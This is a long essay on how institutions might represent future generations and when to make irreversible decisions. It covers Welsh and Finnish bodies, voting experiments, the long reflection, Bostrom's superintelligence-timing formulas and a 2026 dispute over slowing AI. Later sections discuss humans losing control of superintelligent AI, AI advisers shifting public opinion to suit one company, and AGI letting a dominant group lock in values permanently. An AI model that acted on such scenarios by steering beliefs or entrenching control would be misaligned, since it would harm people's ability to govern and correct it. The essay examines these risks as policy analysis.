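Many of today's decisions will affect people born centuries from now, and some of those people will still have to obey today's constitutions. They therefore qualify for a vote under the principle that everyone a decision might affect should have one, but they can't cast it. They can't bargain either, because they have nothing to offer or withhold. They also can't punish the people responsible. Politicians who ruin a fishery, for example, will be dead before most of the people who would have fished there are born.

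Overlapping generations have some influence over one another. A 40-year-old who treats the young badly may need them to pay for her pension at 70, and most people care about their grandchildren. Neither tie extends much beyond a century. In *Representing Future Generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2010) calls the result presentism, a bias in a democracy's laws towards the living. He traces it to ordinary impatience, politicians' short terms, the large number of older voters, and the democratic principle that citizens are the best judges of laws that affect them. He also sees a benefit, because a democracy is less likely than other governments to sacrifice a whole generation for a distant goal. Reforms that weaken presentism could weaken this protection too.

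### The non-identity problem

If a couple conceives a month later than they otherwise would have, they have a different child, because the egg and sperm are different. A national energy policy changes where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so within a few generations it changes who exists. Suppose a country uses up its resources, and the people who live there in 200 years have a wellbeing of 60, on a scale where anything above 0 is a life worth living. If the country had conserved its resources, different people would have lived there, with a wellbeing of 90. Depletion seems wrong, but it makes nobody worse off, because the people with a wellbeing of 60 would otherwise never have existed. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this puzzle the non-identity problem.

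This is a problem for anyone who wants to represent future people, because a representative normally protects particular people from harm. A lawyer acting for the people at 60 would have reason to defend the depletion, since her clients wouldn't exist without it. Theories that derive justice from an agreement have a similar problem because, as Thompson points out, future people can't be parties to an agreement that determines which of them will exist. John Rawls eventually asked each generation to save as much as it would want all earlier generations to have saved. Thompson thinks this could be a good starting point if it doesn't refer to specific individuals.

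One solution is to compare the two futures without asking who lives in them. A wellbeing of 90 is better than 60, whoever has it. This works as long as both futures contain the same number of people. If conservation led to a billion people at 90 and depletion led to two billion at 60, total wellbeing would be higher under depletion (120 billion against 90 billion), but the average person would be worse off. Thompson objects that maximising the total could require ever more people with ever lower wellbeing. So anyone who speaks for future people has to take a position on how many of them there should be, and moral views differ widely on that.

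Living people also influence what their descendants value. A regime that controls every school may teach later generations to be grateful for its rule, so future people's approval of a choice is weak evidence that it was good.

### What giving them power could mean

People who call for giving power to future generations may mean different things. Living people can weigh future people's interests when making decisions, as when a minister takes into account a forecast of sea levels in 2150. They can give someone alive today the power to act on future people's behalf, such as the power to veto laws. Or they can leave decisions for future people to make themselves.

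If power is the ability to affect what happens, the present generation can give future people power only by leaving decisions open for them. A minister who reads forecasts to weigh future people's interests can stop doing so, and a veto cast on their behalf gives power to the representative who casts it. But weighing their interests and appointing representatives can still help future people to have power later, because they can't decide what to do with a forest that an earlier generation has cut down.

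### Commissioners and committees

Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a 2015 law. The commissioner can review how public bodies treat long-term interests and recommend changes. A body must take all reasonable steps to follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another course, so the commissioner can embarrass a government but can't overrule it. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a new motorway near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The First Minister cited its cost and environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much difference Howe made.

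Two earlier offices had stronger powers and didn't last. Israel's parliament created a commission for future generations in 2001. It could demand information from ministries and delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion. When the commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament appointed no successor, and it later abolished the office. Hungary's commissioner, who started work in 2008, investigated complaints about the environment and could challenge official decisions in court. In 2012 Hungary merged the office into the general ombudsman's, where a deputy with less independence now speaks for future generations.

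John and MacAskill, in *Longtermist Institutional Reform* (2021), take these two cases as signs that offices with a veto or similar powers are still too partisan to survive a change of government. They recommend starting with milder bodies, such as research institutes inside government. Their own main example, the US Office of Technology Assessment, casts some doubt on this. It could do little more than write reports, and it produced 750 studies from 1972 to 1995. In one survey, 91% of congressional staff found its reports useful or very useful, and according to one analysis, its work on synthetic fuels helped save about $60 billion. Congress abolished it anyway. It lasted 23 years, far longer than the offices in Israel and Hungary, but a mild and useful body also depends on whoever controls its budget.

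A constitution could protect such an office, but it would then bind later citizens to today's idea of their interests. Thomas Jefferson objected to this kind of rule. *The Four-Branches Model of Government* (Tremmel 2021) argues that each country needs its own design because political traditions differ so much.

Finland gives the task to members of parliament. Its Committee for the Future, set up in 1993, has 17 members, answers the government's report on the future once in each parliamentary term and studies the effects of new technology. Legislators have less reason to abolish a body they sit on. But the committee rarely handles bills, and its members still have to win the next election. Britain has had a less formal group of this kind. *The Long View* (Cargill and John, 2021), a collection of essays by supporters of such reforms, reports that the group, with roughly one full-time member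 of staff, attracted 75 parliamentarians and helped create a bill on future generations.

That bill, which Lord John Bird introduced in the House of Lords, would require public bodies to assess how their proposals affect people living at least 25 years later. John and MacAskill want such "posterity impact statements" for every law with significant effects beyond the usual two to four years. The penalty for a harmful law could be embarrassment, or an insurance premium that legislators pay against the expected damage. The statements should also count a harm in full however late it comes, because at a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm of $1 billion in 200 years counts as only $2.7 million today. But the statements would depend on forecasts, and ministers who want a law have an incentive to choose optimistic ones.

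### Reserved seats and a chamber for the future

A representative of future generations in parliament could vote on laws as well as comment on them. One proposal Thompson discusses would let members of environmental groups elect these representatives. Each member would then have two votes and every other citizen one. Such groups also care about only some of what future people will need. Another proposal would give every citizen a second vote, to elect special representatives who could delay legislation. The government would then have to decide which parties care enough about the future to be allowed to stand. Thompson thinks any such plan must sacrifice either equal votes or free association to create an electorate for people who can't have one. The number of seats is also arbitrary, and proposals usually suggest two, which would seldom be enough to change a result.

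John and MacAskill imagine an upper house for future generations, though they call the idea speculative. Both houses would have to pass every law. Its members would be citizens chosen by lot, some from lists of experts, so none would need campaign money or a party. Decades later, officials would set each member's pension according to how well the house had met its long-term targets. Alternatively, the upper house at that time would set the pensions, knowing that a later house would judge its own decisions.

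This chain could in principle make members care about effects long after their own deaths, but it is fragile. If each house had a 90% chance of judging its predecessor fairly, the chance that ten in a row would do so would be only 35%. A house could also earn a generous pension by influencing what its successors believe. Since each house could block the other, they might fail to agree on any response to an emergency that threatened both the living and the unborn.

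### Citizens' assemblies and changes to the vote

A citizens' assembly is a group of ordinary people, chosen largely at random, who study a question together and recommend an answer. John and MacAskill propose permanent "futures assemblies" of 50 to 250 people who would serve for about two years, earn roughly what legislators earn and choose their own topics. Their advice would not bind the government, but ignoring it could damage the government's reputation. No country had created such a body when they wrote. They are encouraged by Ireland, where an assembly's recommendation led to the referendum that removed the constitutional ban on abortion. In British Columbia, an assembly recommended a new voting system, but the proposal fell short of the required 60% in a 2005 referendum. Both assemblies dealt with questions on which living people had strong views. An assembly that asked voters to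 give up income for people in 2300 might find it harder to persuade them.

Demeny voting, named after the demographer Paul Demeny, would change elections directly by giving parents an extra vote for each child. Suppose a country has 50 million adults, of whom 16 million are raising a total of 12 million children. The parents' share of the vote would rise from 32% to 45%. Parents might use the extra votes to support better schools, or just to lower their own taxes.

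Another possibility is to weight votes by age. If votes were proportional to the years a voter could expect to live, a 20-year-old with 60 years left would have four times the votes of a 70-year-old with 15. Some experimental evidence suggests that a personal stake matters. In *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density influence intergenerational cooperation*, Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021) found that players in a game about a shared resource generally left more for the next generation if they had a 50% chance of belonging to it. The effect disappeared when they heard recordings of people chatting. But no voter today has a personal stake in the year 2300 or will have children alive then. Both schemes shift power among people already alive, and both give up equal votes for adults. Thompson thinks they could still encourage politicians to look further ahead.

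### The United Nations declaration

In September 2024 the member states of the United Nations adopted a Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. They committed to take the needs and interests of future generations into account, to use scientific evidence and foresight in planning, and to make their institutions better at anticipating risks. The declaration isn't a treaty, and no court can enforce it.

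The General Assembly is to review progress at a high-level meeting during its 2028–29 session, with a report from the Secretary-General, so the governments that made the promises will also judge whether they have kept them. The declaration also takes note of the Secretary-General's proposal to appoint a special envoy for future generations. Thompson wrote in 2010 that states had blocked every formal proposal for a UN guardian of this kind, so even taking note of one is new.

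### Experiments with successive groups

Researchers can't wait a century to see which institutions work, so they have run experiments in which small groups stand in for generations. In *Cooperating with the future* (2014), Hauser, Rand and colleagues gave groups of five a pool of 100 units, from which each player could take up to 20. The pool refilled for the next group if the current group took 50 or less; otherwise, all later groups got nothing. After each generation there was an 80% chance of another. Purely selfish players would take as much as they could, because later groups could neither reward nor punish them.

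When players decided individually, 68% took no more than their fair share of 10 units. Even so, the first generation preserved the pool in only 4 of the 18 games that went on to a second generation, and no full pool reached the fourth. In another 20 games, each player proposed an amount and everyone took the median proposal. All 20 pools survived every generation.

Much of this difference follows from the rule itself. If cooperative players take 10 units and the others 20, individual choice preserves the pool only if all five cooperate, while a median vote needs three cooperators. With 68% cooperators, the chance of preserving the pool in a given generation is 15% under individual choice and 81% under a vote. Players also cooperated more often when voting (88%), which raises the chance to about 99%. Hauser and colleagues suggest that some players will hold back only if they know the others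 can't take advantage of them.

The vote has to bind everyone. The pools did much worse when three players followed a vote among themselves and the other two took what they liked. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of these pools lasted 15 generations, compared with 84% when the vote bound all five players. Climate policy has a similar problem, because a country can bind its own citizens but not its neighbours. *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future* (Lohse and Waichman, 2020) found that punishment also helped only partly when players in a similar game could penalise members of their own generation.

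Voting worked because most players already cared about later groups and knew exactly how much they could safely take. If most had been selfish, voting would have destroyed the pool. *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya and colleagues, 2016) tested whether a spokesperson for the future could change what a group wants. The experiment put 180 Japanese students into groups of three, arranged in chains of five successive generations. A group could take the option that paid its members more, which was 3,600 yen in total for the first group in a chain, but this left the next group 900 yen less to choose from. Or it could take 900 yen less and leave the next group's choices unchanged. In seven of the twelve chains, one member of each group was told to negotiate for later groups, though that person's own pay depended on the group's decision in the usual way.

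The sustainable option was chosen by 60% of groups with a spokesperson (21 of 35) and 28% of groups without one (7 of 25). The spokespersons also seem to have persuaded others, since 54% of the other members of their groups ended up in favour of the sustainable option, compared with 28% of people in groups without a spokesperson. The difference was clearest in groups where at least one member had scored as less concerned for others on a questionnaire. Among these, 13 of the 21 groups with a spokesperson chose the sustainable option, and none of the 9 without one did.

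These numbers are less certain than they look, because each group could see what earlier groups in its chain had chosen and may have copied them. Among the first groups, which had nobody to copy, five of seven chose sustainably with a spokesperson and one of five without. This suggests that a spokesperson helps, but the sample is too small to settle the question. Kamijo and colleagues also warn that Japanese students may have felt obliged to do what their professors seemed to want.

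Later results are mixed. In *The impact of imaginary future generations on the preference for carbon tax schemes* (2026), Kuo, Wu and colleagues asked a random half of their respondents in Taiwan to imagine they belonged to a future generation. This made them 11% more likely to choose a carbon tax, though nobody had to pay one. They also describe a study in Bangladesh in which the method worked in rural areas but had little effect in cities, and another study in which it didn't increase donations to environmental groups.

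### Who would control the representative

People born in 2200 can't dismiss a representative who neglects them today, as voters can, or even complain until it is too late. In an experiment by Kamijo and colleagues, 10 of the 33 spokespersons whose final opinion the researchers could identify favoured the option that took money from the groups they were speaking for. The others did as the role required without any reward, but the temptation was only a few hundred yen. An industry with billions at stake could offer a commissioner much more.

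Honest representatives can also do harm if they are wrong about the future. *Evaluation of longtermist institutional reform*, a critique of John and MacAskill's proposals, cites the twentieth-century panic about overpopulation. Experts' forecasts that resources would run out inspired mass sterilisation and coercive population control in India and China. The people who trusted vaguely that humanity would find ways to feed itself turned out to be right. Members of a chamber for the future might well have supported the sterilisations, believing they were saving the unborn from famine.

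Another difficulty is that future people could greatly outnumber the living. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, cite an estimate of 10,000 future people for every person alive today, even if humanity never leaves Earth. In a 500-seat parliament with proportional representation for both groups, all living people together would get a twentieth of one seat. The estimate depends heavily on how long humanity lasts. With 100 million births a year and a constant 0.1% annual risk of extinction, the expected number of future people is about 100 billion, or between 12 and 13 for each living person, which is still enough to outvote the living easily.

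Nobody proposes to divide seats this way, and people can have a strong claim to consideration without getting a matching share of votes. But a government that only weighed everyone's interests equally could face the same problem, because almost any sacrifice by the living would be worthwhile if it slightly improved so many later lives. John and MacAskill therefore propose that a constitution guarantee basic rights to both present and future people.

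### Trustees of the ability to decide

Thompson's solution is to make the representative's task much smaller. He thinks living citizens should act as trustees of the democratic process and leave future citizens at least as much ability to govern themselves as citizens have today. A more demanding version of his principle would have living citizens increase that ability as far as they can without losing control over their own decisions. In either version, trustees make sure that people in 2200 will be able to work out what they want and act on it together, instead of trying to guess it for them.

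Having trustees protect the political process avoids the non-identity problem, since they can keep the process working without knowing who will use it. The number of future people also matters less, because honest courts and elections are worth protecting whether a billion or a trillion people will depend on them. Trustees who may ask only whether a law would limit what later majorities can decide also have less room to bring in their own opinions about energy or population.

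Thompson doesn't claim to solve the problem of accountability, but he expects trustees to grow into a role that has clear duties. His rough model is the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could veto laws on behalf of the common people and answered to nobody while in office. His trustees would have weaker powers. They could suspend a law that seemed to damage future citizens' ability to govern themselves, but an independent court would then review their challenge. A court can check whether a law cancels future elections much more easily than whether it serves people who don't exist yet. The trustees could also make governments publish a yearly account of how much democratic control citizens had gained or lost. They could be experts or a citizens' assembly, which Thompson thinks would have more legitimacy.

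Protecting the democratic process leaves out much of what future people will need. A generation could pass on excellent elections and a ruined climate, leaving its descendants free to choose among bad options. Thompson accepts that living people can be fairly confident about some harms, such as toxic chemicals and chronic disease, but the goal of protecting the democratic process doesn't determine how much they should give up to prevent those harms. That goal also assumes that democracy should continue, which might be disputed by someone who expects people to discover a better form of government.

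Even so, the principle rules out a permanent dictatorship, however wise the dictator, and any avoidable risk of human extinction. It also rules out a government that holds fair elections but lets its officials lose the skill to make decisions without machines, because later voters could not regain control, whomever they elected.

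## When to make irreversible decisions: early or late

Leaving a decision to later generations has benefits and drawbacks. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, worked out the value of delaying projects that nobody can undo, such as flooding a valley.

Suppose a government is considering a dam. There is a 60% chance that the dam will prove 10 units of value better than the untouched valley, and a 40% chance that it will prove 10 units worse. Building now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If a study will show next year which case is true, the government can wait and build only in the good case, which has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6. The difference of 4 is the option value of waiting, and the government should wait if delaying the dam by a year would lose less than that. If workers could remove the dam and restore the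 valley for free, the government could build at once and correct any mistake later, so waiting would add nothing. Option value therefore requires both irreversibility and the prospect of learning something, but it doesn't require a dislike of risk, since the calculation uses only averages.

In this example, nobody else can flood the valley in the meantime. Political choices are less secure. Suppose a society that decides now has a 60% chance of choosing rightly, and that waiting would raise this to 90%. There is also a probability *c* that somebody else seizes the choice first and gets it wrong. Waiting is better if

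*0.9(1 − c) > 0.6*

which is true as long as *c* is below one third. The break-even risk changes with the other assumptions:

| What is different | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% |
| Waiting raises the chance only to 70% | 14% |
| Waiting teaches nothing | 0% |
| The delay uses up a tenth of the value | 26% |
| Whoever seizes the choice has a 30% chance of getting it right | 50% |

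The last row matters in a race between rivals. People who are sure their opponents would ruin everything have the strongest motive to decide early, and they may be wrong about their opponents.

### What there is to learn

A confident society is also likely to see little point in waiting. If it is 95% sure of its answer, it should accept at most a 5% risk of losing the ability to choose, even if waiting would bring perfect knowledge. But most past societies were about that sure of moral beliefs that their descendants find appalling, so a society has reason to start with less confidence than feels natural.

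People also don't know what will become possible. Forethought points out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 refers repeatedly to "the Moon and other celestial bodies", as if the other bodies were an afterthought, although the rest of the solar system contains far more resources than the Moon. The Sun emits about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth. If diplomats had permanently divided up these resources in 1967, they would have done so with little idea of their value.

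Third, waiting could bring better advice, if AI systems become able to find errors in moral and political arguments that people miss. But people would have to recognise the better arguments, and Wei Dai objected that they disagree strongly about which arguments are better. If they can't recognise them, the society's chance of choosing rightly stays at 60%, and it should accept no risk in order to wait.

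Waiting could even lower the chance of a good decision. Suppose one company controls the AI advisers that most people consult. After 20 years, a majority may sincerely favour whatever suits the company. If this reduced the chance of a good decision from 60 to 50%, it would be better to decide now, even if there were no risk of anyone seizing control of the decision. But this kind of drift is hard to tell from learning. A slaveholder in 1750 would have regarded abolition as a corruption of values. We can at least ask how opinions changed, and whether people could hear the other side and reject it. So a society that plans to wait has to protect open debate first.

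### How long people can afford to wait

The risk of losing a choice accumulates every year. This table shows how small the yearly risk must be if the total is to stay below one third:

| Length of the wait | Highest yearly risk |
|---|---|
| 10 years | 4% |
| 100 years | 1 in 250 |
| 10,000 years | 1 in 25,000 |
| 1 million years | 1 in 2.5 million |

Supporters of the long reflection have proposed nearly all of these lengths. Toby Ord wrote of centuries or more, and MacAskill in 2018 of perhaps a million years. The Global Priorities Institute's research agenda, quoted in Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, suggests perhaps tens of thousands of years before a decision such as whether to spread to the stars. MacAskill's rough figures allow for a risk of extinction of at most about 20% this century. If the risk were 20% every century, the total would pass one third after some 180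 years. To keep the total risk at one third over a reflection of 10,000 years, the yearly risk would have to be more than 50 times lower. Ord says that humanity should make itself safe first, but it would then have to stay that safe for longer than any state or institution has existed.

### Hanson's objection

Some critics think the protection would be worse than the danger. The economist Robin Hanson starts from the fact that irreversible change is normal. Hanson (2021), *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, argues that many small choices, which people make in similar ways at about the same time, add up within a few decades to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. For example, nobody decided to rebuild the world's cities around the car, but undoing the result would now take generations.

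To prevent such changes for centuries, some authority would have to control ordinary choices everywhere. Hanson thinks this would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that it could fairly be called world government. People living under it would get used to a static world in which the main business is discussing values, and many would come to see that world as ideal. If ending the period of reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block the decision to end it, and the reflection might go on forever. In terms of the break-even condition, the authority that protects the choice may also be the one most likely to take control of it.

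Defenders reply that the authority could prohibit much less. People could go on changing their cities, customs and laws, and the authority would stop only what nobody could ever reverse, such as human extinction. Hanson answers that almost anything except extinction can be reversed if people are willing to devote enough resources to it. Somebody would therefore have to decide what counts as irreversible, and could decide to suit themselves. Still, the defenders' reply meets much of the objection. An authority that only had to prevent the settlement of other star systems would need to watch rocket launches, but could leave people's daily lives alone. It couldn't, however, stop values from drifting in the meantime.

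Another defence is that even a stagnant and heavily policed world would be better than extinction or some of the other futures that competition might produce. The disagreement here is partly about values. Hanson has described in detail a future in which copies of human brains run as software and do most of the work, and he would prefer even an unregulated version of it to a reflection that never ends. Many supporters of the long reflection find that future horrifying. Someone who doesn't think present values should steer the far future has less reason to accept the drawbacks of a period spent refining them.

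Defenders also note that for most of history people lived in societies that hardly changed, so a static world might not be as unnatural as Hanson thinks. But those societies changed slowly because nobody knew how to change them faster, so no government had to stop people from doing it.

MacAskill's point that superintelligence could make the reflection much shorter is another answer to Hanson. To see how much this could help, suppose, as a simple model, that the chance of choosing rightly starts at 60% and rises towards 90%, with each decade of reflection closing about 63% of the remaining gap, and that the risk of losing the choice is 1% a year. Waiting up to about 40 years is then better than deciding at once, but the best time to decide is after 13 years, when the overall chance of success is 72%. If people could learn ten times as fast, the best time would be after three and a half years,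 and the chance would be 86%.

Waiting a few years would avoid most of what Hanson fears, since no authority would have to prevent change for centuries. But faster computers speed up only the thinking. People would still need time to understand, debate and accept the conclusions. If they skipped this and adopted whatever the AI recommended, they would be handing it the decision rather than making a better one themselves.

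### What delay costs, and who pays

Besides risking the loss of the choice, waiting postpones the benefits. Bostrom (2003), *Astronomical Waste*, estimates how much is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly ten trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling it would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. Anyone who wants as many good lives as possible would seem to have an overwhelming reason to hurry.

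Bostrom concludes instead that someone who counts all possible future people should put safety ahead of speed. Galaxies last for billions of years. If their resources are usable for one billion, a delay of 10 million years wastes 1% of them, and reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would make up for that loss. Any delay that people could realistically cause is far shorter. But someone who counts only people alive today has to balance the danger of a catastrophe against the danger that those people will die of old age before a long delay ends.

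Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out the second case. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and the average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately therefore raises life expectancy, compared with never launching it, if

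*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

where *x* is the probability that it kills everybody. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%.

This compares only now and never. If safety research reduces the danger, people may do better to wait for a while. Let *p* be the risk of extinction from launching today, and *r* the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let *m₀* be the present yearly death rate of 1 in 40, and *m₁* the later rate of 1 in 1,400. The best waiting time is then

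*t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]*

or zero if this comes out negative. The formula gives the following waits:

| Risk from launching today | Research cuts it by 1% a year | By 10% | By 50% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

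The formula implies that people should wait longest when research moves at a moderate pace. If research is very slow, waiting adds little safety, and if it is very fast, people don't need to wait long. The formula also implies that people should accept a lot of danger. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, they should launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%, because after that, waiting would lose them more life expectancy through ordinary deaths than it would gain them through added safety.

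These results depend heavily on whom we count. If the risk of launching starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, people alive today do best to wait a little over nine years. Someone who counts all possible future people, and expects resources to last a billion years, would wait about 170 years if nothing else could go wrong. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of launching against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. If those carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, the best wait falls to about 38 years. So even for someone who counts all possible future people, the resources lost by waiting hardly affect the timing, while a small yearly risk of extinction affects it a lot. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that people who mainly value their own survival should accept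 even more risk.

Bostrom doesn't present the results of his 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, as a verdict on what to do. In the forum version, he says that he had planned to analyse the other perspective too but left it for future work. One critic in the discussion of the paper predicted that people would cite its narrow calculation as general support for speeding up. The reply was that concern for existing people may be one part of a more plausible ethical view, and that it helps to study the parts separately. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the paper's accelerationism abhorrent in present circumstances. By the paper's model, he should be more willing than most to gamble at 58, but he sees the race to superintelligence as a threat to his chance of reaching 65.

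His reaction is consistent with the mathematics if he thinks the risk is high and waiting would reduce it. People may also refuse a gamble that would increase their expected years of life. Few would bet their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining time, and when Bostrom allows for this reluctance, the best waits become longer. He also finds that the answer varies between people. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose by hurrying, so giving extra weight to the worst-off favours an earlier launch. Effective treatments for ageing that didn't need superintelligence would favour a later launch.

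Bostrom's more detailed models distinguish the time before anyone can build superintelligence from a pause between building and releasing it. Researchers can learn much more once they have the system to test, so a month of delay helps most during the pause. His advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means building the system quickly and then pausing before release, usually for months or a few years. The people in charge should base the length of the pause on test results, and extend it if the system keeps failing.

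A badly designed pause could do more harm than good. Researchers might move to less scrupulous countries, or a national-security exemption might shift the work to the armed forces and make a coup easier. Chips and algorithms could also keep improving, so that AI would advance in one dangerous leap when the pause ended. A pause might also never end. People could decide on each new launch date to wait a little longer, and the decision-makers could always belong to a healthy age group that prefers to wait. Bostrom therefore sees some advantage in a leading developer pausing alone, because its pause would end when a competitor caught up. A worldwide ban would be harder to evade but more likely to become permanent.

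### Agreements that are easier early

Some decisions become harder the longer they are delayed, because they depend on nobody knowing who will win. Suppose two rivals are racing for a prize that the winner will keep, and each values resources in proportion to the square root of its share, like the cautious AI in the earlier example. If each has a 50% chance of winning, each would find a guaranteed 25% of the prize as good as the race. Both would therefore prefer any split that gives each of them more than 25%, and an equal split is the obvious choice. Once one rival has a 95% chance, it will want at least about 90%, and after it has won, it has no selfish reason to share anything.

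The Windfall Clause makes use of this. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI proposed it in 2020 as a binding promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extremely large, for example more than 1% of world output. That would be over a trillion dollars a year, far more than any company has earned. Suppose a company thinks it has a 1% chance of making $5 trillion in a year and promises half of everything above $1 trillion. It will owe $2 trillion if it succeeds, but the expected cost when it signs is $20 billion, and the goodwill of governments and employees might be worth that much.

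Such promises may become harder to make over time. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 and raised $81.3 billion, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A company that makes the promise after going public has to persuade investors who paid for a claim on those profits.

The main weakness of the clause is enforcement. A company that controlled superintelligence might be stronger than the courts, and long before that it could hide profits in subsidiaries or reinvest them. The clause also distributes money but not control, so the board would still decide what the AI does. The clause would work better alongside rules that gave outsiders some power over the company before it became so rich.

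Countries could make similar bargains. Forethought suggests that the United States might promise to share power and benefits with China and respect its sovereignty, in return for a slower and safer race. It points out that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie and a 20% chance of nothing. Eric Drexler, known for his early work on nanotechnology, has similarly argued that for most people, whether AI creates abundance at all matters much more than whether they get a larger share of it. But China would accept only if it believed that the United States would keep its promise after winning.

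An early agreement can settle some questions and leave others open. For example, countries could decide now that nobody may claim resources outside the solar system without international consent, without deciding who will eventually get them. Forethought also suggests rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of the Earth's. Countries give up little by agreeing to such a rule while none of them is close to triggering it.

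### The dispute over pacing AI in 2026

Several heads of AI companies asked for a delay in the autumn of 2026, shortly after one of Anthropic's leading researchers resigned. Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He didn't deny that a delay could do harm, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also called for a slowdown.

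President Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown within two days. He told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He saw AI as a contest with China and wanted minimal regulation, and he and his allies dismissed the warnings as exaggerated or self-serving (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). China didn't welcome the proposal either, calling pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*.

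Trump's slogan rests on two assumptions. The first is that the winner will control what it has built, which the company heads doubt. The second is that slowing down would let China win. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds this less likely than many people think. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American work so closely. They learn from American models, copy methods that have already worked, and sometimes obtain secrets. If American companies held back each new model for six months, Chinese developers would have six months' less progress to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power would use up part of the American lead, but probably not all of it. Nobody has tried such a slowdown, but if these estimates are roughly right, the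 United States could slow down somewhat without an agreement with China.

A single company has much less room to wait. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so one that waits alone may fall behind a less careful American competitor. A law that bound all of them would remove this danger, leaving only the danger of falling behind foreign competitors.

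The politics changed in November, when the Democrats won the midterm elections decisively and investors who expected tighter rules sold AI shares. NDTV's *Could AI Development Finally Slow Down After Blue Sweep?* cites a poll in which 73% of Americans thought technology companies had done too little to prevent harm to society. On 30 November, Amodei (2026) returned to the subject in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and Anthropic began to act on it by delaying the main training of its next large model by at least six weeks, from November to January. UA.News reports that the company moved dozens of engineers to safety and security work and will wait longer if it isn't satisfied by January. This is close to what Bostrom recommends, because the length of the delay depends on results. Smaller experiments continue, so Anthropic will lose somewhat less than six weeks of progress.

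According to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, Amodei also asked Congress to let the government halt the development of any model that is too powerful to contain easily. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. Hours later, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, because people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. Such a limit could postpone the most dangerous step for much longer than 90 days.

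In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz is sceptical of the strategy behind these proposals. Anthropic hopes its example will make other companies more careful, but to set an example it has to stay near the front, which also pushes the others to go faster. Mowshowitz doesn't think this trade-off is worth it, because he considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate. Six weeks would do little about a danger that takes years of research to reduce.

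At the end of November, Congress hadn't passed any of the proposed limits on the pace of AI development. Lawmakers were negotiating over three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips and related technology, which could become law with the annual defence legislation. The bills would slow China more than the United States, giving American companies more time to be careful. A bill that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in June, to pause data centre construction until Congress has passed safeguards, was still in committee. Even if it passed, it might have little effect for some time. Praveen Agrawal, who runs OakNorth bank's Indian business, told NDTV that the capacity already under construction should keep AI models improving through 2028. If he is right, a legislature that wants to slow AI by limiting data centres has to act about two years before it needs the slowdown.

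## What makes a decision permanent, and how to keep it open to revision

Nearly every political settlement in history has ended. Hitler's "thousand-year" empire lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire fell after about a century. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, list the usual causes: foreign powers invade, leaders die and their successors disagree, new technology changes what people value, and subjects or soldiers rebel. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, could remove all these causes. A dominant group could then keep a society's values fixed for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

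History contains some permanent decisions, many of them decisions to destroy. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, gives the example of the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusaders killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe. Nobody has been as successful at preserving a set of values unchanged.

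A choice can last because nobody can change it, or because the people who could change it never want to. To cover both cases, Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in as an event after which far fewer outcomes remain likely. They admit that this definition doesn't distinguish a ruler who rashly locks in his first ideas from a society that has reflected for so long that it probably won't change its mind.

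### AI systems that enforce a fixed rule

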